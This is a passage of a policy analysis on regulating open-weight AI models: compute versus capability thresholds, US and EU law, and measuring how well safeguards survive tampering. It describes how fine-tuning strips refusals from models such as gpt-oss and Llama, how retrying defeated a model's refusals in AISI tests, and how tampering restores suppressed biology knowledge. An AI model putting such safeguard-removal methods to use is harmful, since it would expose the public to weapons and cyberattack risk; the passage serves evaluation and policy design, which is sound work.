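Suppose the closed-model threshold is 70 points on some test, modification adds 10 points, and the margin is 5. An open model then reaches its threshold at an as-released score of 55. If testers have already removed the safeguards and fine-tuned the model, their score includes the 10 points, and the threshold should be 65. Applying the 55-point threshold to that score would count the effect of modification twice.

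Developers increasingly test modified models. OpenAI and Meta both include fine-tuning in their plans for open releases, so their tests already account for much of *g* and they need to lower the threshold only for exposure. A developer that tests the model only as released needs a larger reduction, and a fixed reduction may be too small for the largest models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between models with safeguards and models stripped of them widens with model size.

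The right margin for exposure depends on how well closed providers control their own models. A company that vets customers and stops abuse quickly keeps many attackers away from a dangerous ability, and an open release removes that protection. Less protection is lost if the company already sells fine-tuning with few checks. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that their more generous treatment of closed models assumes effective internal governance.

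Their counterargument is that open models can make society more resilient, because defenders can adapt them, share safety tools and depend less on a few companies. Thresholds might also rise over time if outside users help identify threats. But Tse and colleagues argue that net risk falls only if defensive improvements spread faster than both the growth in the models' capabilities and the spread of access to attackers.

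The condition is hard to meet at the moment of release. An attacker can use a downloaded model the same day, while a hospital has to find and repair its vulnerable systems before it benefits. Resilience also varies between countries, but a released model is available in all of them at once, and an attacker can choose the weakest target. A lower threshold is therefore the safer starting point for a model that introduces a new level of danger. The argument that release helps defenders is stronger when attackers already have an equivalent model.

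### Intolerable risk and safety margins

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, start from the harm that society should refuse to accept when they set thresholds. Their definition of intolerable risk covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes to social values. Besides weapons and cyberattacks, they consider discrimination, deception, toxic content and socioeconomic disruption. They fear that a narrow focus on catastrophic misuse will draw attention away from harms that models already cause.

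That criticism of the company frameworks is reasonable, but most of the additional harms do not belong in a durability rule. Tamper resistance helps when an attacker wants an ability that a safeguard has suppressed. A biased hiring system can harm thousands of applicants without anyone attacking its safeguards. Other rules can deal with such harms without making every open release pass a fine-tuning test.

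The advice on setting thresholds applies better here. Raman and colleagues recommend comparing a model with a suitable base case and distinguishing "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk. They consider defining thresholds directly by the likelihood and severity of harm, but estimates for rare catastrophes tend to span a very broad range, with no clear place to draw a line. They call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and favour "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, set in consultation with people outside the companies.

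That margin covers uncertainty in the estimates and in the safeguards, so it is separate from, and added to, any reduction for wider exposure. In the earlier example, testers who had fine-tuned the model would use a threshold of 65 points. If their results could be 4 points too low, a cautious regulator would lower it to 61. OpenAI's description of its tests supports such a margin, since OpenAI treats the ability found in any single round of testing as a lower bound.

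### Where leading open models stand

A model can trail the frontier and still cross a fixed threshold, because the frontier keeps moving. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity. The paper covers Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

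AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, as well as simulated networks that a model had to attack without human help. One network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open model | Closed model with similar results on short tasks | Result on the 32-step attack | Cost of a long network run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier | $46 |
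| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier | $1.19 |

The same long run cost about $85 with either Opus model. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame this by retrying a few times.

These results do not show that GLM-5.2 meets Meta's example of a high-risk network attack, which requires a model to complete the attack undetected. On average, GLM-5.2 stalled after about step 11, in a network with no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms. But AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability and says it probably underestimated them slightly, whereas Meta would fine-tune an open model before rating it. The tests also do not establish whether GLM-5.2 could produce the kind of software exploit that would by itself earn a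 high rating.

Open models look closer to OpenAI's High level. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. On AISI's short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI's statement also covers GPT-5.3-Codex, an open model had matched a High-rated one on individual hacking skills by June. GLM-5.2's weaker record on long attacks makes the comparison less certain.

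Newer models have since appeared, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, which Hedlin listed in September among the most capable open models. He also warned that China might distribute more dangerous models, citing an assessment of GLM-5.2 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 once its weights were public.

A lag of four to seven months after OpenAI's September rating of Astra would put open models at the Critical level between January and April 2027, but this is only a rough estimate. Some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has observed were in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them. Defenders should use this interval to prepare, without relying on its length.

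The position in biology is less clear, because AISI's comparison covers only cybersecurity. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions and at troubleshooting laboratory work. Using outside data, it also estimates that open models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months. OpenAI's models were approaching its High threshold for biology in June 2025. If that gap holds in biology, open models would have come similarly close between October 2025 and February 2026.

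This is an extrapolation from general ability, and a developer that filtered its training data could have produced a model with much less knowledge of biology than its other scores suggest. Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling indicated that it added no material danger beyond existing open models, but not whether those models had already crossed a threshold like OpenAI's.

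## Training compute or capability tests as the legal trigger

A law needs a trigger that a regulator can check and a court can uphold, whereas a company framework can let the developer decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Legislators in the United States and Europe have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### Counting training compute

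One way to estimate training compute starts from the model's design and uses the approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Many recent models are sparse, meaning that only some of their weights work on any given token, and only those active weights count. Take an invented open-weight model, Model M, with 50 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations

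The other way starts from the hardware. Suppose an AI chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Training Model M then takes about 6.7 million chip-hours, or four weeks on 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $13 million, and training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million.

Lawmakers like compute as a trigger because a developer has to book the chips and so knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. An inspector can check the figure against invoices and usage logs, and nobody has to agree on what a virology score means. A developer can lower a test score by testing badly, but to lower its compute it has to train a smaller model or train for less time. A compute threshold also covers hazards for which no good test exists.

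The compute figure is less reliable near the threshold. Model M is 4% below the European threshold of 10²⁵, so its status depends on whether the law counts fine-tuning, abandoned runs and generating synthetic training text. An inspector who assumed that the chips ran at 45% of their peak speed instead of 40% would estimate 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

### The FRONTIER Act's compute line

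The FRONTIER Act would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. A developer therefore could not stay under the threshold by splitting training into two stages.

Fine-tuning by others after an open release does not count towards the original developer's compute total. But the wording may cover a company that builds on someone else's open model. If the original training run counts towards that company's total, a little extra training on a model just below the threshold would make the company a frontier developer. California's vetoed SB 1047 addressed this case with a separate threshold for fine-tuning.

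Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer's duties depend on the developer's size, measured over the previous 36 months. Each tier in the table adds duties to those of the tier above it.

| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
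| Large | Over $50m | At least $1bn | Publish a safety framework, commission a yearly outside audit, register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5bn | At least $10bn | Retain a licensed verification organisation that reports at least every six months |

In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defends this design as a way to spare start-ups. It suits audits, which are expensive, but is a poor fit for a durability rule because the danger of published weights does not depend on the publisher's revenue.

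A well-funded laboratory with no sales could release a very dangerous model and be required to produce only the basic report. That report has to describe the catastrophic-risk assessments conducted under the developer's safety framework. Only large developers must have a framework, so a smaller developer might have no assessments to describe.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce, raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider raising them at least every two years. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) presents this as a way to keep the law aimed at developers whose work poses catastrophic risk. The Act would direct the Under Secretary to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with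 less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, and only Congress could do that.

### What the bill would do about open weights

The FRONTIER Act defines deployment to include making a model available for modification and copying, so an open-weight release qualifies. Publishing the weights of a model the developer already hosts counts as a "substantial modification" if the change requires a new risk assessment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the criteria.

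In either case, the developer must publish its report before or at release. It could post the report and the download link together, leaving the regulator no time to object. That is tolerable for a hosted model, which the company can later restrict. Published weights need to be reviewed before release because the company can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

The bill does not require safeguards to survive fine-tuning. Its duty to protect weights from theft and tampering covers only "nonpublic" weights, so an open release does not breach it.

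The duty to report incidents fits open models awkwardly. Unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident. If a licence forbids users to remove safeguards, the developer could arguably have to report every stripped copy it learns about. It could avoid these reports by allowing any modification in the licence.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is stricter than the comparison Thinking Machines used for Inkling. A developer may disregard hazardous information only if the public can already get it in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so it could not excuse a release by pointing to another open model that gives the same answers. The definition may have a loophole, because it covers help with weapons only when that help "is not publicly available". A developer might argue that anything a downloadable model provides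 is public.

The strongest power in the FRONTIER Act is the emergency order. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary may suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order normally lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. The Secretary may make a restriction conditional on specified safeguards, so an order could in principle forbid publication until the safeguards pass a fine-tuning test. Such an order is the closest the bill comes to a durability rule.

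An order made after publication would achieve less than one made before. It would cover fine-tuned and merged versions, and later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so someone unconnected to the company who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside assessment or incident reporting. Outside assessment includes any certification required before release, so a state could not demand an independent durability certificate, even for a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, for which the bill itself requires nothing. A direct state ban on releasing models with weak safeguards might survive, since it falls less clearly within those three subjects.

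### The bill's prospects and the state laws

In September LegiScan still listed the bill as pending in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Attention had moved to the Senate. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said that a separate bill from Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had also stalled by 29 September. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

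State law is further along. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with a June 2026 draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act. All three set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and require large developers to publish safety frameworks. They differ mainly on enforcement. Developers have 15 days to report a safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. The maximum fine per violation is $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat offenders in New York. Neither state requires developers to prove that safeguards survive fine-tuning.

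### The European rules

The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks but can argue that the model is an exception.

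The Commission can also designate a model below the compute line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users, among other things. It can also raise or lower the line as technology changes. The EU can use either power to deal with a small but dangerous model, whereas the American bill provides no way to do so.

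Open-source models get only a partial exemption. If the licence is free and the weights are public, the provider need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model that counts as posing systemic risk loses the documentation exemption, and its provider must then evaluate the model, test it adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

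Providers of open models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations do not have to produce technical documentation, which is where they would record their training compute. This leaves an odd gap just below the threshold. The Commission can still ask for information, but it first needs a reason to do so.

The Act's reference to adversarial testing does not mention fine-tuning. Developers who sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to define risk tiers by what a model can do and to use safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure. The code, however, gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure, and it calls for developers to take their release strategy into account. For an open-weight model, this amounts to a duty to make safeguards withstand tampering.

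The code does not specify how large an attack a safeguard must withstand. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Providers that do not sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. Still, the European rules already contain the outline of a two-step trigger, in which compute brings a model under supervision and capability determines which safeguards it needs.

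According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging across state and international rules on publishing safety frameworks. There is no such consensus on how much compute should bring a model under those rules.

### How well compute tracks hazard

Compute tracks ability reasonably well among models built at the same time with similar methods, but the relationship weakens as methods improve. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. In DeepSeek's own comparison, V3 answered 59% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly and Llama 51%. Under the European threshold, the weaker model would be presumed to pose systemic risk, while the stronger one, which used less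 than a tenth of the compute, would not.

Those models are two years old, and a science quiz does not test whether a model is dangerous, but sparse designs make the same problem likely for newer models. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need more than 330 trillion training tokens to pass 10²⁶ operations, over twenty times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. A developer could therefore build a very capable sparse model without coming near the American threshold.

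A fixed compute threshold tracks capability less well as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations when a law passes would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the leading developers will use better methods and more compute together, so the first model to reach a new level of danger will usually be above the threshold. This is a good argument for using compute to supervise the frontier, but it is weaker for open weights, where the dangerous release may come from a later developer using less compute. If the first model with a hazardous ability is closed and well guarded, a later developer that publishes its model's weights can still add a great deal of harm.

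Distillation further reduces the compute that followers need. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model gains some of the large one's ability. The compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small one's total. The AI Act does count the compute used to generate artificial training data, which covers part of the compute behind distillation. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention generating training data.

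Training compute also doesn't account for what users can gain by running a model repeatedly. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a hacking task, and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 100 times has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. AISI recorded a cost of $1.19 for one long network run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and at that price 100 attempts would cost $119. Repetition helps most in cybersecurity, where software can check immediately whether an attack worked. In biology, each attempt may take weeks in a laboratory, so extra computing at run time helps less.

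Specialised models are harder to cover with a compute threshold. A model trained on genetic sequences may need far less training compute than a chatbot to help design a dangerous virus. The FRONTIER Act would exclude many such models whatever their size, because it covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate, lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A durability rule for biology would need a similarly low threshold.

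A compute threshold can also cover too many models. A huge model trained on filtered data could exceed the threshold yet provide little information about viruses. Since one compute figure covers the whole model, a regulator cannot use it to determine which hazard the safeguards should address.

### Testing for the hazard itself

A capability test measures danger much more directly than training compute does. It would identify a distilled or efficient model that a compute threshold could miss, and it can give separate results for biology and cybersecurity. But it has its own problems as a legal trigger, the first of which is that its results depend partly on chance.

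Suppose the threshold is 70 correct answers on a 100-question test, and Model M would get 72% right on a very long test. Model M would score below 70 by chance on nearly three in ten 100-question tests, if each used new questions. With 1,000 questions, the chance of scoring below 70% drops to about 7%. But good hazard questions are hard to write, and realistic exercises are harder. If AISI's 70 short hacking tasks are a random sample of all relevant tasks, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

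More realistic tests also cost more. Software can mark a set of questions in hours, but a trial of whether novices can do laboratory work with a model's help takes months and needs participants and supervisors. A legal trigger that relied on such trials would be too expensive to apply to every model.

Capability test results arrive late, after the developer has paid for training and perhaps announced a release. OpenAI took about four weeks to confirm Astra's Critical rating. This delay is a serious flaw in a rule meant to protect a model during development, but it matters less in a rule about release, which only requires a result before the developer releases the weights. The law would have to make the developer wait for that result, which the FRONTIER Act does not do.

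Experts can disagree about what a test score means, such as how many correct answers amount to the "meaningful" help in OpenAI's High threshold for biology. A regulator can reduce these disputes by naming the test and the passing score in advance, but the more precisely it does so, the more easily developers can tailor their training or testing to it.

Using a test alone also creates a practical problem. If the law covers any model that scores above 70, every developer has to run the test to find out whether the law applies, including universities and small companies whose models have no realistic chance of reaching the threshold.

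### Compute first, then a test

The two triggers work better in sequence. Compute would decide who must test, and the test would decide who must show that their safeguards are durable. Let *C* be a model's training compute, *L* the compute line, *S* its measured ability in a hazard domain and *T* the threshold for that domain:

- If *C* > *L*, the developer must test the model before release.
- If the test then gives *S* ≥ *T*, the developer may publish the weights only with safeguards that pass the durability test.

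Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the first step in 2025. Their bill would make developers over a compute threshold submit models to a Department of Energy programme for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations and notes that open-source publication counts as deployment. The second step would be to add a durability requirement for models that test above a hazard threshold.

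A regulator can set the compute line low if crossing it triggers only a capability test, and only models found dangerous must then prove that their safeguards are durable. Suppose that 100 open models a year exceed a low line and ten of them are dangerous. Twenty exceed a high line, including six of the dangerous ones. Testing costs $500,000 per model and proving durability costs $20 million. Testing all 100 models and requiring proof for the ten dangerous ones would cost $250 million. Requiring proof for all 20 models above the high line, without testing, would cost $400 million and miss four dangerous models. These numbers are invented, but the two-step rule costs less whenever testing is much cheaper than proving durability.

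| Trigger | Models that must prove durability | Dangerous models covered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High compute line alone | 20 | 6 of 10 | $400m |
| Low compute line alone | 100 | 10 of 10 | $2,000m |
| Low compute line, then an accurate test | 10 | 10 of 10 | $250m |

If the test missed one dangerous model in ten, the sequence would still cover the other nine, at a cost of $230 million. It would do much worse if developers could easily hide what their models can do.

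The compute threshold would have to fall as methods improve, while the hazard threshold could stay the same. But the compute threshold cannot keep falling indefinitely, because the full test would become too expensive relative to training. On the earlier assumptions, a model at 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.4 million to train, so a $500,000 test would add more than a third to that cost. Below some level of compute, a cheap automated question set should replace the full test, and only models that score high on it should be examined more closely.

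### Model M under each rule

Suppose Model M scores 72 on the virology test, two points above the threshold, but its training compute is just under 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer wants to publish the weights under a free licence.

| Rule | Does it cover Model M? | Duties before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, SB 53, RAISE Act or the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No, the model is below a tenth of the compute line | None |
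| EU AI Act | Not as a systemic risk, unless the Commission designates it | Copyright policy and training-data summary |
| Capability test alone | Yes | Proof of durability |
| Compute line of 10²⁵, then a test | No | None |
| Compute line of 10²⁴, then a test | Yes | Test, then proof of durability |

The last row gives the right result without making every small developer take the test. The EU could reach that result by designating Model M, which would require the provider to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. But the Commission must first learn of the danger, and an open model can spread worldwide before anyone raises an alert. A durability law should therefore keep the power to designate models that the compute threshold misses. It should also require developers below that threshold to notify the regulator before release if they distilled their model from one that has already crossed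 a hazard threshold.

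## Measuring capability when the weights can be changed

Testing a model only as released can badly understate how dangerous it is. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gpt-oss-120b scored zero on questions about making biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained it, the model outscored human experts, whose baseline was about 20%. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them too, so a regulator should compare the best score an attacker could reach with the danger threshold.

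### One measurement with two uses

For a given model and hazard domain, let *C*(*B*) be the highest hazardous capability that any attack costing at most *B* can bring out. (*C* here stands for capability, not training compute.) If *S*(*a*) is the model's score on the hazard test after attack *a*, then:

*C*(*B*) = the maximum of *S*(*a*) over all attacks *a* that cost *B* or less

The attacks include fine-tuning, clever prompts and added tools. *C*(*B*) never falls as the budget grows, because an attacker with more money can still choose a cheaper attack. Testers can try only some of the possible attacks, so their result is a lower bound on *C*(*B*), apart from chance variation in the scores.

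The same measurement can both trigger the durability requirement and show that a model meets it. Let *C*₀(*B*) be the result for the model without its safeguards, *C*ₛ(*B*) the result for the safeguarded model the developer wants to publish, and *T* the danger threshold:

- If *C*₀(*B*) ≥ *T*, the requirement applies.
- If *C*ₛ(*B*) < *T*, the model meets the requirement.

This makes the danger threshold, *T*, the pass mark. The circumvention cost is the smallest budget at which *C*ₛ reaches *T*, so a model passes if its circumvention cost is higher than *B*.

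The table gives invented scores for four models, with a threshold of 70 points and an attack budget of $100,000.

| | Score as released | Without safeguards, *C*₀(*B*) | Safeguarded, *C*ₛ(*B*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 52 | 58 | 56 | Requirement does not apply; developer may publish |
| Model 2 | 41 | 81 | 62 | Requirement applies and the model passes; developer may publish |
| Model 3 | 9 | 81 | 79 | Requirement applies and the model fails; developer may not publish |
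| Model 4 | 47 | 66 | 73 | Results conflict; test again |

Model 3 has the lowest score as released because it refuses nearly everything, but it is the most dangerous of the four after an attack. Model 2 has the same underlying ability as Model 3 but much better safeguards.

Model 4's results should not occur if testing is perfect. Safeguards suppress ability, so an attacker should do no better with the safeguarded version than with the unsafeguarded one. The safeguarded version's higher score probably means that the team testing the unsafeguarded version missed an effective attack, although chance could also explain a small difference. A cautious regulator would treat Model 4 as covered by the tamper-resistance requirement and failing it until better tests showed otherwise.

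If *C*ₛ(*B*) can never exceed *C*₀(*B*), the rule reduces to letting the developer publish if *C*ₛ(*B*) is below *T*, because a model that is safe without its safeguards is also safe with them. Measuring *C*₀(*B*) is still useful. It is usually easier because testers do not have to defeat any safeguards, and a result below *T* makes the harder test unnecessary.

The two measurements nearly coincide when safeguards are cheap to remove. If an attacker can fully strip them for a cost *r* and spend the rest of the budget on further training, then:

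*C*ₛ(*B*) ≥ *C*₀(*B* − *r*)

For refusal training, *r* is tiny compared with a budget of $100,000, so a model that triggers the requirement and relies on refusals alone will almost always fail it.

If the developer filtered the pretraining data, there is no version of the model without safeguards to test. Building one would mean repeating the training with the hazardous text left in, which could double the cost. The developer could instead train two small models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and use them to estimate the difference at full size. It could also skip measuring *C*₀(*B*), assume that the requirement applies, and test only the model it plans to publish.

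### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is one of the most detailed published attempts to measure *C*(*B*) for a model before release. The company imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a model of that quality from scratch.

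A seven-figure budget is large for this model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Even $1 million would be nearly a quarter of that.

OpenAI's staff acted as the attacker, using the company's own reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for good answers. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% while preserving its general ability. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third field in OpenAI's framework, because the model was far from the High threshold and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

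For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist questions and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It then used four main tests:

- multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually gain from experience;
- ProtocolQA, which involves correcting errors in published protocols;
- long-form questions covering five stages of creating a biological threat;
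- TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished protocols from scientists' own laboratory work.

OpenAI compared the results with its closed model o3 and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
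| ProtocolQA | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form threat questions | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly higher |

The fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline only on the long-form questions. The model card, which covers a slightly later version of gpt-oss, puts o3 ahead on tacit knowledge as well. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

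For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. It kept a professional-level set for the final test. Training raised the score on that set by less than the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that the result was three points below o3's. The company also ran five exercises in simulated networks, and no model completed any of them without help.

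The cybersecurity training probably achieved little because there were few easy gains left. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI tried several other ways to raise the score, and none added more than four points.

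OpenAI also estimated how much repeated attempts would help. It fitted a curve in which *k* attempts are worth only *k*ᵅ independent ones, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*ᵅ)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. If, for illustration, *p* is 5% and α is 0.5, a hundred attempts count as only ten, and the chance of at least one success is 40% instead of 99.4%. OpenAI estimated from its own data that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker studying a private copy of some software could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live network would probably attract attention.

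### From the results to a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity even after the fine-tuning. OpenAI also judged that the release would add little to what existing open models could do in biology. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

In the terms used above, OpenAI estimated *C*ₛ(*B*) for a budget of about a million dollars or more and found it below *T*. gpt-oss probably resembles Model 1 more than Model 2, since its safeguards seem to have made little difference to what a determined attacker could achieve. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved the amount drawn from several biology datasets. It then trained both gpt-oss and its closed model o4-mini, whose training data had no such reduction, to stop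 refusing, and found that their biology scores were similar.

The study's main weakness is its measure of *T*. OpenAI relied heavily on o3 being below High, but METR (2025), an outside evaluator that reviewed the method, noted that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for that rating. OpenAI was already treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. o3 may therefore have been only slightly below the threshold, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to o3.

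In its comparison with open models, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the competing models, and it gave most of the competitors no web browsing. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with models that were already available, and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. This strengthens its conclusion that the marginal risk was small, but doesn't affect whether gpt-oss was below the High threshold.

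All the comparison models are now well behind. OpenAI's newer models have reached High and Critical in cybersecurity, and Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek's V4 series have replaced the open versions OpenAI tested. The Next Web's headline, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, goes further than AISI, which still found open models some months behind in cybersecurity.

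A developer that repeated the study today could not use o3 in the same way. A competitive new open model would probably exceed o3 in cybersecurity, but that alone would not show whether it had reached High, so the developer would need to test the model directly against the threshold. Comparing the new model with current open models would give an up-to-date estimate of marginal risk, but those models may already be above the threshold.

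### What prompting misses

Many safety tests change only the prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much such tests miss in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They saved several versions from each method and added one model published by other researchers, for 65 models in total.

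They then tried 11 attacks on each model. Five searched for prompts that would bring the knowledge back, and six changed the weights or the model's internal calculations. They measured recovery with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores about 25%. The table shows their results for the original model and the best version from four of the eight methods.

| Model | Before attack | After best prompting attack | After best tampering attack |
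|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A regulator who tested only with prompts would have passed representation rerouting easily. The method cut the score by 44 points, and prompting recovered only two. Tampering recovered 40, or about 91% of the loss. The knowledge was still in the model, or enough of it was for a little training to restore it.

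The fine-tuning attacks were small, with at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step added more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Tamper Attack Resistance held up much better, but it had damaged the model, which scored 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original. A developer could pass a durability test by ruining its model, so testers should report general ability alongside *C*ₛ(*B*).

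Fine-tuning also gave a conservative estimate of what prompts could achieve. Che and colleagues found that the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best of their five prompting attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and matched or beat private prompting attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. A tester who has already fine-tuned a model is therefore unlikely to learn much more about its worst case from prompts alone, though the five models on which the private attacks did better justify trying both.

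The results of the 11 attacks overlapped heavily, and three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. A test suite might therefore need only a few well-chosen attacks. But all 65 models were built from one fairly small Llama model, so larger models and newer safeguards may behave differently.

### A gap that grows with scale

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared models of different sizes with and without their safeguards. They defined a model's effective dangerous capability as:

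accuracy on hazard-related questions × share of dangerous requests it complies with

The safety gap is how much this figure rises when someone removes a model's safeguards. Researchers measured it in Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. To remove the safeguards, they fine-tuned the models on 51 harmful examples or on harmless data. For all but the largest Llama, they also used a method that edits the weights without further training.

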